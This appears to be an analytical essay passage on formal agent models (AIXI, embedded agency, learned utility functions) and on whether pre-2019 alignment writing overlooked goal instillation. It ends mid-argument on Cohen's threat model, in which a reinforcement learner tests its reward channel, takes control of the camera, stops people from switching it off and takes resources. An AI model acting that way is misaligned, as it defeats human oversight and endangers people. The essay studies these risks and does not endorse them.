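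*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same difficulty for a capable AI system trying to help a toddler. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, or may pursue something in terms that the system can see make no sense. The system could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by choosing how to set up its questions.

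A usable $G$ therefore requires either an assumption about how the policy plans or facts about its inner workings. In the one-page planner, the first line provides those facts. Finding the equivalent facts in a neural network would require a theory of what counts as a goal inside the network.

The same point limits the argument that, because conflicting desires are wasteful, capable systems will come to behave as if they had a utility function. If a utility function can take whole histories as input, every policy already maximises some such function. A trader who pays to swap his stamps for paperclips and back again, for example, maximises a function that values swapping. We can call him inconsistent only if we restrict the function to what he owns at the end of the day and assume that he prefers more money to less. The argument therefore works only if the function's inputs are restricted,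 and anyone who tries to write a utility function must restrict them too.

### What the function takes as its input

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that AIXI-like models assume a "utility oracle", a function built into the agent from the start that gives a consistent value to any state of the world. He tests the assumption by trying to write such a function for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in all the space it could ever reach. The difficulty lies in the function's input, the state of the world, since the goal fits into one sentence and the output is a single number.

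If the utility function takes the agent's observations as input, the designers have to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like to the agent's sensors. Paperclips that the agent can't see add no utility. Millidge therefore expects it to spend its time staring at the ones it has, because it would lose utility by looking away to make more.

That prediction depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose it scores one point per step for each paperclip it sees. It sees 5 now and can fetch 20 more from the next room, which takes three steps during which it sees none. Over 10 steps, staying earns 50 points and fetching earns 7 × 25 = 175. Fetching is already better over 4 steps, by 25 to 20, so only an agent that plans fewer than 4 steps ahead would just stare. But a far-sighted agent has a related fault. It would choose 20 paperclips that it can bring back over 1,000 that must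 stay in the next room.

Defining the utility function over observations also causes a problem when the agent changes its sensors. If it adds a new kind of camera or switches a camera off for repairs, the function no longer receives the input the designers wrote it for.

The function can instead take as input the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world, as in Hibbard's model-based proposal, and so count paperclips that the agent isn't observing. But to fix the function in advance, designers have to know how a future system, perhaps far more intelligent than they are, will represent paperclips. If the system later reorganises its concepts, a fixed function won't adjust. Millidge thinks this is probably impossible to get right in advance for complex goals, though he says he can't prove it.

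Millidge exempts games such as chess and Go, because their rules fix what there is to represent and a test for a win is easy to program. Even there, a planner that can't search to the end of the game needs a way to value unfinished positions. Deep Blue's programmers wrote rules of thumb for this, while AlphaGo used a neural network that had learned to estimate the value of a position. Outside such games, Millidge expects developers to build agents that learn their utility function from examples.

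In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces the model of the world in which its designers stated its goal. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and is meant to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, which would leave the old utility function with nothing to evaluate.

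AIXI never has an ontological crisis, because its objective depends only on its percepts, and the set of possible percept sequences stays the same whatever the agent learns about physics. De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

He proposes translating the function instead. Let $O_0$ be the set of states in the old model and $O_1$ the set in the new one. If $\phi$ maps each new state to a state in the old model, or to a probability distribution over old states, then the old utility function $U$ gives values to the new states as well:

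$$U_{\text{new}}=U\circ\phi$$

The agent assigns each new state the average value of the old states that correspond to it. To choose $\phi$, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. The models should agree about what each action does and what the agent will then observe.

His test case is a corridor that the agent believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search program looked for the best pair of maps between the old and new models. In the best of ten runs, it matched the end cells and the cells next to them with their old counterparts, and split the middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The translated utility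 function gives 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, as common sense would suggest.

The result would be less satisfactory if the agent had originally wanted to stand in the second cell from the left. The same maps would then give the second cell of the new corridor a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of about 0.5. We cannot determine from the structure of the two models whether the middle cell is half of what the designers wanted, so choosing a translation rule partly amounts to choosing a goal.

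De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible movements never change, so it wouldn't help if the agent replaced its camera. A model that included ontological crises would need a map between world models and a standard for judging whether the map had preserved the goal.

Such crises may be less common than the physics example suggests. Demski and Garrabrant observe that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which describe the world in terms of tables and chairs. People can therefore keep their values when physicists revise their account of what tables are made of. An agent whose goal depended on such everyday concepts might be equally robust, but its designers would still need to locate those concepts inside it. Demski and Garrabrant leave open what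 happens to values if the high-level concepts change radically.

### A goal that is part of the world

In AIXI, the environment can alter every percept but not the formula that defines the agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another paper by Wyeth and Hutter, describes the original AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" whose policy can't be changed by anything in the environment.

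A real system stores its goal somewhere, and anything that can modify that storage can change the goal. Suppose the paperclip planner makes 10 paperclips a day, and each night there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault changes "paperclips" to "stamps" in its first line. If the planner's model of the world leaves out its own code, it predicts that it will make 1,000 paperclips in 100 days. The correct expected number is about 634. The planner could make 990 if it spent the first day on a safeguard that prevents the fault, but its model would show only the loss of 10 paperclips.

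To correct the model, we can make the function part of the state of the world. If $w$ is the rest of the world, the agent then needs the probabilities

$$P(w',u'\mid w,u,a)$$

which describe how an action $a$ changes both the world and the function. The grid in which Everitt and colleagues studied reward tampering already has this structure, since the reward function in use there can change from one step to the next. Formal models can therefore represent a goal that the world can alter. Their authors still have to supply the function that the agent starts with, and to stipulate which function it uses to judge a future in which the function has changed.

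Demski and Garrabrant think the difficulty is more fundamental than one missing variable. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter him. Emmy is smaller than her world, and no sharp boundary separates her from it. She is made of the same materials as that world, so she can improve herself or be damaged. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good theory of embedded agents like Emmy.

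Emmy has to work to keep a goal. Her future self is just another part of the world, so Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between preserving her own goals and building a successor that shares them. If the successor is more capable than she is, she can't check its plans by predicting them in detail. She has to trust it as a driver trusts himself to handle a route he has planned only in outline. Demski and Garrabrant report that existing results on this kind of trust cover only limited kinds of decision procedure, such as agents that aim for a good enough outcome. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also discusses embedded agents, including whether an agent's design intention stays the same as the agent evolves.

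*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) puts the agent inside its own model of the world by replacing the environments that AIXI considers with "universes", each of which includes both the agent and its surroundings. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it is also uncertain about what it will do. It predicts its own actions along with its percepts, and each action it takes is evidence about which universe it is in.

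An agent's choice can depend on whether it believes another agent's choice is correlated with its own. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate they get 0.6 each, if both defect they get 0.2 each, and if only one defects it gets 1 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will defect, because it gets more by defecting whatever the other does. But suppose the agent believes that the other runs a similar program and will make the same choice with probability 0.9. Cooperating then has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and defecting has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, so the agent cooperates.

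The source of the goal hasn't changed, though. A percept still consists of an observation and a reward, and Meulemans and colleagues define the value of a universe $\lambda$ after a history $h$ as

$$V_\lambda(h)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k\;\middle|\;h\right]$$

This is AIXI's sum of rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The expectation now covers the agent's own behaviour as well as its environment's, but it still averages reward.

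The self-model comes close to filling the gap. A universe can contain an agent that follows any of a wide range of policies, so the agent can assign some probability to the hypothesis that it always moves right. But when it chooses an action, it sets aside its prediction of what it will do and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. It can be uncertain about its own behaviour but not about its goal, which the definition fixes. Meulemans and colleagues list as an open problem how an embedded agent could safely change its own goal structure while staying aligned with its earlier version's goals.

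### Goals that form and change through learning

The agents discussed so far start with a goal, even if the world can later alter it. But people acquire many of their goals over time, and neural networks acquire theirs, if they have any, during training. Defenders of the formal models reply that learning a goal poses no special problem, because a utility function can depend on what the agent has learned.

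This is correct for agents like Dewey's value learner. We can combine its candidate functions, weighted by $P(u\mid h)$, into one:

$$U(h)=\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

$U$ never changes. For example, it can assign 10 to a history in which the owner asks for paperclips and gets 10 of them, and 0 to one in which he asks for stamps and gets 10 paperclips. The agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser throughout, although it seems to acquire a goal when the owner speaks. Everitt and Hutter likewise have their agent learn a utility function from rewards, and can still prove theorems about it.

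The designer still has to supply the learning rule, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that a bad rule brings back the original problem. If the rule counts whatever the owner wants as valuable, the agent might give him a drug that makes him want only more of the drug, which is easy to supply. $U$ would assign this history a high value, and the agent would be pursuing exactly the objective it was given.

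A constant utility function cannot represent every change of goal. Suppose a man collects paperclips until he is thirty and stamps from then on. We can describe him as having one constant function that values paperclips acquired before thirty and stamps acquired afterwards, or as having one goal and then another. Both descriptions agree on what he collects, but they differ on what he would do at twenty-nine if someone offered him a pill to prevent the change. With the constant function, he would refuse it because he already values the stamps he will collect later. If he cares only about paperclips and foresees the change, he would take it. To represent him in the second case, a model needs a rule for how his utility function changes, and following that rule may lead to outcomes that score lower under his current function.

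Training by reward looks more like the second case. A weight update is not an inference about which utility function is true, and developers don't write down a rule $P(u\mid h)$ for the network to follow. A value learner is a good model of a system designed to learn values, but whether it is also a good model of a trained network depends on $T$.

Some systems may have no single utility function. Demski and Garrabrant note that in the standard theory, an agent stays unified over time because it starts with every hypothesis it will ever need and then rules some out. An agent smaller than its world has to think of new possibilities as it goes, and they expect such agents to "get into wars with their future selves". Such an agent may also contain parts that work against each other. For example, a system that builds houses might assign the stairs to a subsystem that optimizes only the stairs.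 If the system finds its subsystems by trial and error, some of them may pursue objectives that nobody chose. This is the problem Hubinger and colleagues describe, and it can arise inside an agent even if its overall goal was specified correctly.

The argument from waste gives such a system a reason to become more consistent, but Millidge replies that consistency uses resources too. Checking that one's preferences agree across every possible situation takes more computation than any real agent has. The trader who loses a fee twice a day can protect himself without a complete utility function, by noticing that he keeps losing money and no longer trading.

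Treating a learned function as one more parameter also hides the fact that the function will contain errors and that a planner will select for them. Suppose an agent has learned to score 1,000 plans. It scores 999 correctly, at between 0 and 10, but gives 50 to a worthless plan. Picking a plan at random would select the worthless one once in a thousand times, but picking the plan with the highest score will select it every time. Millidge says that AIXI "sweeps under the rug" this conflict between the planner and the function.

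Theorists can include the conflict in the model. Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilization, a rule by which the agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $f$ of its options. If the average error over all the options is at most $c$, then the expected error of the pick is at most $c/f$. In the example, the worthless plan has an error of 50 and the other 999 plans have none, so $c$ is 50/1,000 = 0.05. An agent that picks from the top 1 per cent chooses among ten plans, so it picks the worthless one a tenth of the time, and the expected error is 5. However, the designer has to know $c$. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent has no special reason to keep using the rule when it rewrites itself.

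Millidge hopes that a planner which pushes a learned function beyond the examples the function was trained on will act incoherently and so be less dangerous. One reader objected that the best choices for *any* utility function are coherent, so a planner with a broken function could pursue a bizarre goal very competently. The objection is sound for a planner that actually maximises the function, and the formal theory makes this easy to see.

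Defenders can also say that an idealisation may leave out whatever it isn't about. Demski and Garrabrant sympathise somewhat. They imagine a programmer who complains that nobody could ever run a theorist's model, and a theorist who replies that it helps them understand something that also occurs in programs they can run. They side with the theorist, and say that their complaint about AIXI is not that it can't be run. But they add that a simplification sometimes makes a model too unlike the thing it is meant to explain. They think AIXI can teach us about the part of agency that resembles updating beliefs by the rules of probability, but that embedded agents also have to solve problems of a different kind.

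The two networks in the corridor matched perfectly in training but behaved differently once the door had moved. A goal that nearly matches the training objective therefore doesn't always lead to nearly the same behaviour. Physicists can ignore friction when it changes the result only a little, but leaving out $T$ and $G$ can't be justified in the same way.

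## Did the formalism mislead its users? The written record

Using AIXI does no harm if one remembers that it leaves out $T$ and $G$. Critics say that many people forgot, and that the models made forgetting easy, because a model in which the agent always has the objective its designers wrote cannot represent the omission. We can test part of this historical claim on texts from before 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues named the inner alignment problem.

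### A test for the texts

The charge is that the formalism *hid* the problem of instilling goals. A text supports this charge if its author goes from "the designers specify X" to "the agent wants X" without mentioning that the agent must somehow be made to want X. If the author mentions this step but doesn't pursue it, the text supports the milder claim that researchers knowingly *set the problem aside*. A text that mentions no designer supports neither claim, and one whose author works on the step is evidence against the charge.

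The test is easy to misuse. The programmer of the one-page planner gives it a goal by typing a line, so an author who has such a program in mind can leave out the step without making a mistake. The omission matters when the author draws conclusions about advanced AI in general, or about systems that learn. The test also applies only to wording, and people can understand a distinction but have no reason to mention it.

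### The texts, from 2007 to 2018

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) builds an ideal decision system from a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. His example is the decision whether to give penicillin to a girl with pneumonia, where her survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0.

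Yudkowsky's post takes the utility function as given, like the list of actions. But its subject is how people confuse means with ends, and it mentions no designer. Yudkowsky says that nobody could build a real AI this way, and the complications he mentions are that long plans multiply the options and that events cause further events. He doesn't say where the function comes from, though he does say that people don't know where their own values came from. The post supports neither claim.

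One remark comes closer. Yudkowsky says that someone could develop an agent that maximises only its genetic fitness, and that it is a mistake to think it would starve without a separate desire for food. He is right about an ideal planner, which would eat because starving lowers its fitness. Hubinger and colleagues later argued that training tends to favour proxies, such as a liking for food, because acting on them takes less computation. The two claims are compatible, but a reader who knew only the first would learn that such an agent is possible but would not learn how likely training is to produce one.

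*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) argues that an AI system with harmless goals may still do harm. Omohundro expects sufficiently advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, and in doing so to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. The system thus arrives at its own utility function, whereas in AIXI's descendants a designer supplies it. Omohundro's argument assumes a system that already seeks goals, so it begins after the step we are looking for.

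His spoken version is looser. In the transcript, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he supposes that "we" also want a chess player to play checkers, and says that it must then decide which game "it" wants to play. He moves from what we want to what the machine wants within one sentence. By the test, this supports "hid", although a sentence from a talk is thin evidence.

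In 2013 Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, published *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, an essay answering people who thought that a superintelligent machine would do what we meant because it would understand our instructions. Matthew Barnett quotes the central passage in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Bensinger argues that when programmers write the utility function of a "seed" AI, which then improves itself, their imperfect grasp of human values still determines its actions long after it understands those values fully. They can't avoid this by telling the seed to become friendly once it is clever enough, because someone has to turn that sentence into code.

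Bensinger clearly separates *understanding* a goal from *wanting* it, but he doesn't separate *specifying* a goal from *instilling* it, since his seed AI wants whatever its code specifies. The passage supports "hid", though he has the excuse that he is discussing a program whose utility function somebody has written by hand.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi, and that building one with such a simple goal would be easier than building one with human-like values. *We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), asks how exactly it is easier to make a very intelligent machine that really wants to calculate the digits of pi. A program that calculates them is easy to write, but it isn't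 intelligent and has no goals.

A commenter under the post added that, to give a learning system the goal of counting sand, designers would need some way to translate the sentence "count the sand" into a goal. With such a translator, they could also try "count the sand without causing harm" or "do what is good". The simple goal might still translate more reliably, but its advantage would be smaller than its short description suggests.

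Bostrom's remark is only a comparison, though, and could be true even if both machines were extremely hard to build. Before the book appeared, he had cautioned that his thesis that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence does not mean it is easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. Chapter 12 of the book treats loading values into a system as a problem in its own right. The book as a whole therefore counts against classing Bostrom with the writers who skip this step, though someone who read only the sentence about Boracay could do so.

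Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* opens with the hope that equations can define the behaviour of future AI systems before anyone builds them. He imagines a company called Omniscience, whose AI talks to everyone and learns a model of society too large for any human to understand. The chief executive gives up guiding it and tells it to maximise profits. It does so, breaking social norms whenever it can avoid the legal consequences, and Hibbard concludes that the AI's explicit instructions must include those norms.

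Hibbard stresses that people could not design the AI's knowledge, because the AI learns it, and he thinks they couldn't build in detailed safeguards for the same reason. Oddly, though, in his opening story the chief executive's instruction becomes the AI's goal as soon as it is given. Hibbard later raises two serious concerns that the story doesn't address. He argues that an AI should learn human values statistically, because people can't put them into rules, and he worries that a system may depart from its design intention as it evolves.

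MIRI's *Four Background Claims*, an introduction to its views, states that computers "do exactly what you programmed them to do". Its example is a very clever machine programmed to carry out whatever plans it expects to lead to a cure for cancer, which may include kidnapping people for experiments. The forum post replies that the quoted statement is true only of individual machine instructions, and that "execute plans that lead to a cure" is not one of them. A programmer with an accurate world model and a search procedure could write a program that does this, as with the one-page planner. The inference fails for a trained network, because its developers program only the training procedure. MIRI's claim is about computers in general, so the passage supports the view that the formalism "hid" the problem.

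Other MIRI texts are more careful. Nate Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, writes that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task, which is a point about specification. But the institute's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, includes the missing step. It says that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must also "somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them".

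The agenda then turns to a different difficulty, that nobody can write out all of a person's intentions in a form a machine can use. It proposes that agents learn values from data, as programs learn to identify cats in images when nobody can write down a rule. This comparison covers only half of the requirements the agenda has just set out, because a program that learns to identify cats doesn't thereby want there to be cats. MIRI had named the problem of getting an agent to hold a goal and then went on to a different one, so the agenda supports "set aside".

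The most formal of these texts is also one of the plainest cases. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, write that humans have one key advantage over a more intelligent machine: as its designers, "we get to decide the AGI's goals". They assume that an agent chooses its policy to maximise its utility function, and they define misalignment as the expected gap between two functions:

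$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\;\big|\,u_{\text{human}}(h)-u_{\text{agent}}(h)\,\big|\;\Big|\;\pi\;\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the history that results when the agent starts with policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$. The first function is the designers' valuation of $h$ and the second is the agent's, with both put on a common scale.

The designers of the network that learned to go right in the corridor set "go through the door" as its objective. If we enter that objective as $u_{\text{agent}}$, the formula's two functions are identical and the misalignment is 0, even when the network goes to a blank wall instead. To get any other number, we would have to know which function the network itself pursues, if it pursues one, but the definition takes that function as given.

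Everitt and Hutter relate their agents to neural networks. They suggest that a network's different configurations correspond roughly to an agent's hypotheses about its environment, and that the network's tendency to favour some configurations corresponds to the probabilities the agent gives those hypotheses. In this comparison the weights stand for beliefs, so nothing in the network stands for the goal. Everitt and Hutter warn against over-interpreting results about ideal reasoners when thinking about practical agents, but this warning is about how well a network updates its beliefs.

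| Text | Wording or step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* | A utility function is one of four parts of an ideal system | Neither, since no designer appears |
| Omohundro, paper | Goal-seeking systems come to represent their goals as utility functions | Neither, since it starts from a system with goals |
| Self-Aware Systems, talk | We want it to play checkers, so it must decide what it wants | Hid, in one spoken sentence |
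| Bensinger's essay | The programmer writes the seed's utility function | Hid, for a hand-written program |
| Bostrom's book | Simple goals would be easier to build in, but loading values is a problem of its own | Against "hid" |
| *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* | The AI must have social norms in its explicit instructions | Hid |
| MIRI's *Four Background Claims* | Computers do exactly what you programmed them to do | Hid |
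| Soares's paper and MIRI's agenda | The system must be "deliberately constructed to pursue" the goals | Set aside, in the agenda |
| Everitt and Hutter | "we get to decide the AGI's goals" | Hid |

The verdicts vary even within MIRI, which published one text that skips the step and another that names it. Its introductory wording is therefore a poor guide to what its researchers knew. The title page of Everitt and Hutter's paper refers readers to the work on reward tampering that replaced it. In the 2021 version of that work, Everitt and colleagues still analyse agents that optimise a given reward signal, but they explicitly confine themselves to outer alignment. Between the two papers, Hubinger and colleagues had distinguished outer from inner alignment, so people using the same kind of model could now say that they were leaving inner alignment out.

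### The dispute over what MIRI had said

Barnett wrote his essay after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. The model followed ordinary instructions sensibly and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Some people said that MIRI should therefore become more optimistic, since its writers had predicted that machines would take wishes too literally. MIRI's defenders answered that the difficulty had always been getting a machine to care about human values, not getting it to understand them.

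Barnett thinks this answer leaves out a third task, which he calls value specification. A system might understand human values and yet lie about them or stay silent, so solving value specification requires a function that developers can actually consult to find out how good any outcome is. He argues that GPT-4 comes close to providing one, because people can ask it about an outcome and get roughly the judgement an average person would give. He claims that MIRI's writers expected both specification and instillation to be hard, and that specification now looks easier than they had made it sound. He says explicitly that he isn't claiming GPT-4 cares about human values.

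His best evidence is a 2017 talk by Soares, which used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cares about. The broom pursues its objective perfectly, so the story illustrates only a failure of specification.

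Yet in the same talk, Soares also says that the critical work is mostly in designing a good process for learning values *and* in ensuring that the "sorta-argmax process", the part that looks for the best action, "is correctly hooked up" to the resulting objective. He doesn't rank the two tasks. In a later post, he says he has "long said" that most of the problem lies in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and less in choosing what to point it at. The sentence from the talk shows that he knew about the second task in 2017, but not that he already considered it much the larger.

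Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He considers it straightforward in theory to get something into a machine's predictions, but hard to get it into the machine's preferences. On his account, the complexity of human wishes matters because it increases how much has to be transferred from the predictions to the preferences. He compares progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well be part of the finished machine but were never the main obstacle to building it.

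This makes the old stories coherent if complexity always multiplied the difficulty of instilling a goal. Barnett protested that he had never claimed MIRI expected machines not to understand people, which was the claim Yudkowsky was refuting. Another participant tried to summarize both positions fairly. In that summary, Barnett's point was that the message pointing to human values has become very short, because a program can "call GPT and ask it what's good", and Yudkowsky's was that the machine still has to care about the answer. Barnett accepted the summary.

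A reply to it pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it makes a dangerous machine safe. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. They seem right that a language model is more convenient. But whether the rest of the system acts on the model's answer depends on how developers built or trained that system, which was Yudkowsky's point.

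Bensinger argued that preferences should be harder to get right than predictions because reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs. A flaw in its reasoning about one subject tends to spoil its reasoning about others, whereas a system with the wrong preferences can be just as good at astrophysics. One reader replied that developers choose what training penalises, so if half of the training examples penalise bad conduct, a bad preference is penalised as much as a false belief.

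In his response, Bensinger describes a machine whose developers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it comes to want digits of pi instead, but believes that producing diamond is the best way to get them, perhaps because it has worked out what its programmers want. Training can't penalise this machine more than one that really wants diamond, since both behave the same way. The example shows that penalising behaviour can't guarantee a particular goal, but not that training will usually produce the machine that wants pi. The reader he was answering remained unconvinced. Barnett accepted that getting a machine to care about a goal is a separate task from specifying it, and based his argument on specification.

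His reading of the texts is mostly sound. The broom and the genie both pursue exactly the objective they have, and a newcomer would learn from them that the danger lies in how the objective is worded. MIRI's defenders are also right that people at the institute had written down the problem of instilling a goal before 2019. So the record fits the charge that the examples the formalism's users chose to explain AI risk rarely depended on this problem, but it is hard to reconcile with the stronger charge that the formalism kept them from seeing the problem at all.

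### Why instillation got attention late

If the formalism led to this choice of examples, authors who reason from AIXI should skip the step more often than those who don't. Everitt and Hutter fit this pattern, as does Hibbard, while Bostrom, who writes mainly in prose, discusses the step. But *Four Background Claims* skips it by appealing to how computers work, without mentioning an ideal agent. The comparison to an over-literal genie is also older than AIXI. Everitt and Hutter trace it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960, forty years earlier. A genie that grants exactly the wish it hears has no trouble holding a goal, so people could learn to overlook the problem from that picture alone.

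A second explanation is that researchers expected to write AI by hand. Anyone who plans to type in the utility function has no separate problem of getting the agent to hold it, or has only the problem of making the code correct. Bensinger's seed fits this explanation well, and so does a later remark by Soares. He said that one possible argument for worry would have been about a mathematically simple seed AI that grew up with little exposure to humanity. He didn't recall people making that argument, and said it wouldn't apply to language models.

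In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant says that the easiest and fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrow algorithms, and contrasts this with what someone would build from the ground up with safety in mind. At least one person close to MIRI's work therefore expected machine learning to come first, but thought a careful builder would prefer a more transparent design. On that view, researchers could reasonably study agents with a written goal while forecasting systems without one, because they aimed to have a safer design ready. However, such research would teach them little about the systems that did arrive.

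Hand-coding also can't explain the texts written with learning systems in mind. Hibbard wanted values to be learned statistically. Everitt and Hutter discuss DQN, a network trained by reward to play Atari games, and AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi, but in their account the designers still decide the goals.

The remaining explanation is that researchers had no capable trained systems to study. Hibbard's examples of dramatic progress at the time included a DeepMind program that had learned seven Atari games. The designers of such a program want a high score and the program gets one, so nothing prompts anyone to ask what else it might be pursuing. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Without systems that plainly understood instructions, it was harder to show the difference between understanding a goal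 and holding it.

The lack of systems can explain why few people worked on instillation, but it explains less well why authors failed to mention it. Hubinger and colleagues stated the problem in 2019 largely from theory. Someone could have made the same argument five years earlier, and MIRI's agenda stated half of it in a sentence. Authors seem to have lacked a vocabulary that kept the two objectives apart. The models may have contributed to that by using a single symbol for both, but so did the ordinary habit of saying that a programmer gives a machine a goal.

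### What readers took from the texts

To know what readers believed, we have to look at what they wrote, because a text's accuracy doesn't determine whether it misled them. The evidence in their writing is scattered.

Newcomers could look up the vocabulary in places such as the AI Alignment Forum's wiki. Its entry *Terminal Value*, last edited in March 2014, states that if an artificial general intelligence has "a utility or reward function", its terminal value, meaning its ultimate goal, is to maximise that function. This equates having such a function with having the goal of maximising it, the two things that later critics worked hardest to separate. The entry also cautions that the concept doesn't usefully apply to every AI, but a reader could easily take this as a remark about simple programs.

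A reader defending Yudkowsky in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* distinguishes understanding from wanting. In his paraphrase, a machine told to make humans happy would put everyone on a dopamine drip. It would know its programmers considered this a mistake, but it wouldn't care, because they hadn't programmed it to want what they wanted. The reader gets Yudkowsky's conclusion right but still describes wanting as something programmers put in.

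The forum post on choosing a utility function was written to correct this idea. Its author thought the idea might keep beginners from contributing to the debate, but admitted he had never seen anyone argue for it explicitly, so he quoted introductory documents that might give that impression. One commenter directed him to reinforcement learning, as though that field had settled the matter. Another was surprised by this and called the post "not only correct but uncontroversial, at least among experts". The first commenter then explained that he had only assumed the author didn't know the field.

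Turner's admission that he had expected trained agents to pursue reward, even after his doctorate, is stronger evidence. But it comes from one researcher, and Hubinger had the opposite impression of the field. Nobody in these exchanges had counted how many readers were confused, and people who write about a confusion are more likely than most to have had it or seen it in others. The evidence establishes that some readers, including at least one expert, made this mistake, but not what proportion did.

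In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Tor Økland Barstad, a reader who had followed MIRI's work for years, describes a milder effect. He had never thought that the institute expected machines to misunderstand language. But he was puzzled by how much attention it gave to outer-alignment-type problems, and by how often its authors thought at the level of utility functions. He called this a suspicion about their thinking that he couldn't confirm from the little he had seen of it.

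Bensinger defended utility functions as an extremely useful abstraction, since many questions about AI are hard to discuss without saying that a system prefers one outcome to another. But he conceded that "we should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment". He thought MIRI had left it out of its introduction to corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) because the authors could illustrate that problem, and the obstacles they had run into, without discussing inner alignment.

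## Whether AIXI's reward-seeking carries over to trained systems

A theory can correctly predict what agents will do without explaining how they get their goals. The best-known prediction from AIXI is that a capable enough agent will take control of its own reward. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that, given certain assumptions, sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners in general would do this. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder, a technology news site, that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Turner accepts the prediction for AIXI but doubts that we can learn anything from it about the systems developers train.

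### A number on a box

Cohen goes through the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He first sets aside the difficulty of saying what we want by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent has to learn from experience which actions raise its reward.

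Two hypotheses then fit everything the agent has seen. The reward could be the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera records, which is the proximal model. The two numbers are identical as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so the agent can't use past data to tell which model is right. But an agent that believes the distal model will try to improve the world, while one that believes the proximal model will try to control what is in front of the camera.

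The agent could test whether its reward comes through the camera by holding up a slip of paper with a different number on it. Because the reward does come through the camera, the agent would receive the number on the paper and drop the distal model. Cohen's agent can therefore test what produces its reward, whereas the network in the corridor never tested which of its habits had earned the reward.

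He needs six assumptions to conclude that it will do so and act on the answer:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it understands what information is worth.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. If it has a rich enough choice of actions, some plan would probably give it lasting control of its reward.
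6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

The last two make tampering catastrophic. People would switch off an agent they caught faking its reward, so to keep getting reward for years, the agent has to stop them first. Cohen thinks it would then keep using resources on security, even to cut the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

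Whether the agent runs the test at all depends on a trade-off, which we can work out for an invented case. Suppose it earns 0.8 per step by doing its task. The test takes one step, during which it earns nothing. If the proximal model turns out to be true, the agent can control the camera from then on and earn 1 per step. If it gives that model a probability of $p$ and has $N$ steps left, testing is worthwhile when

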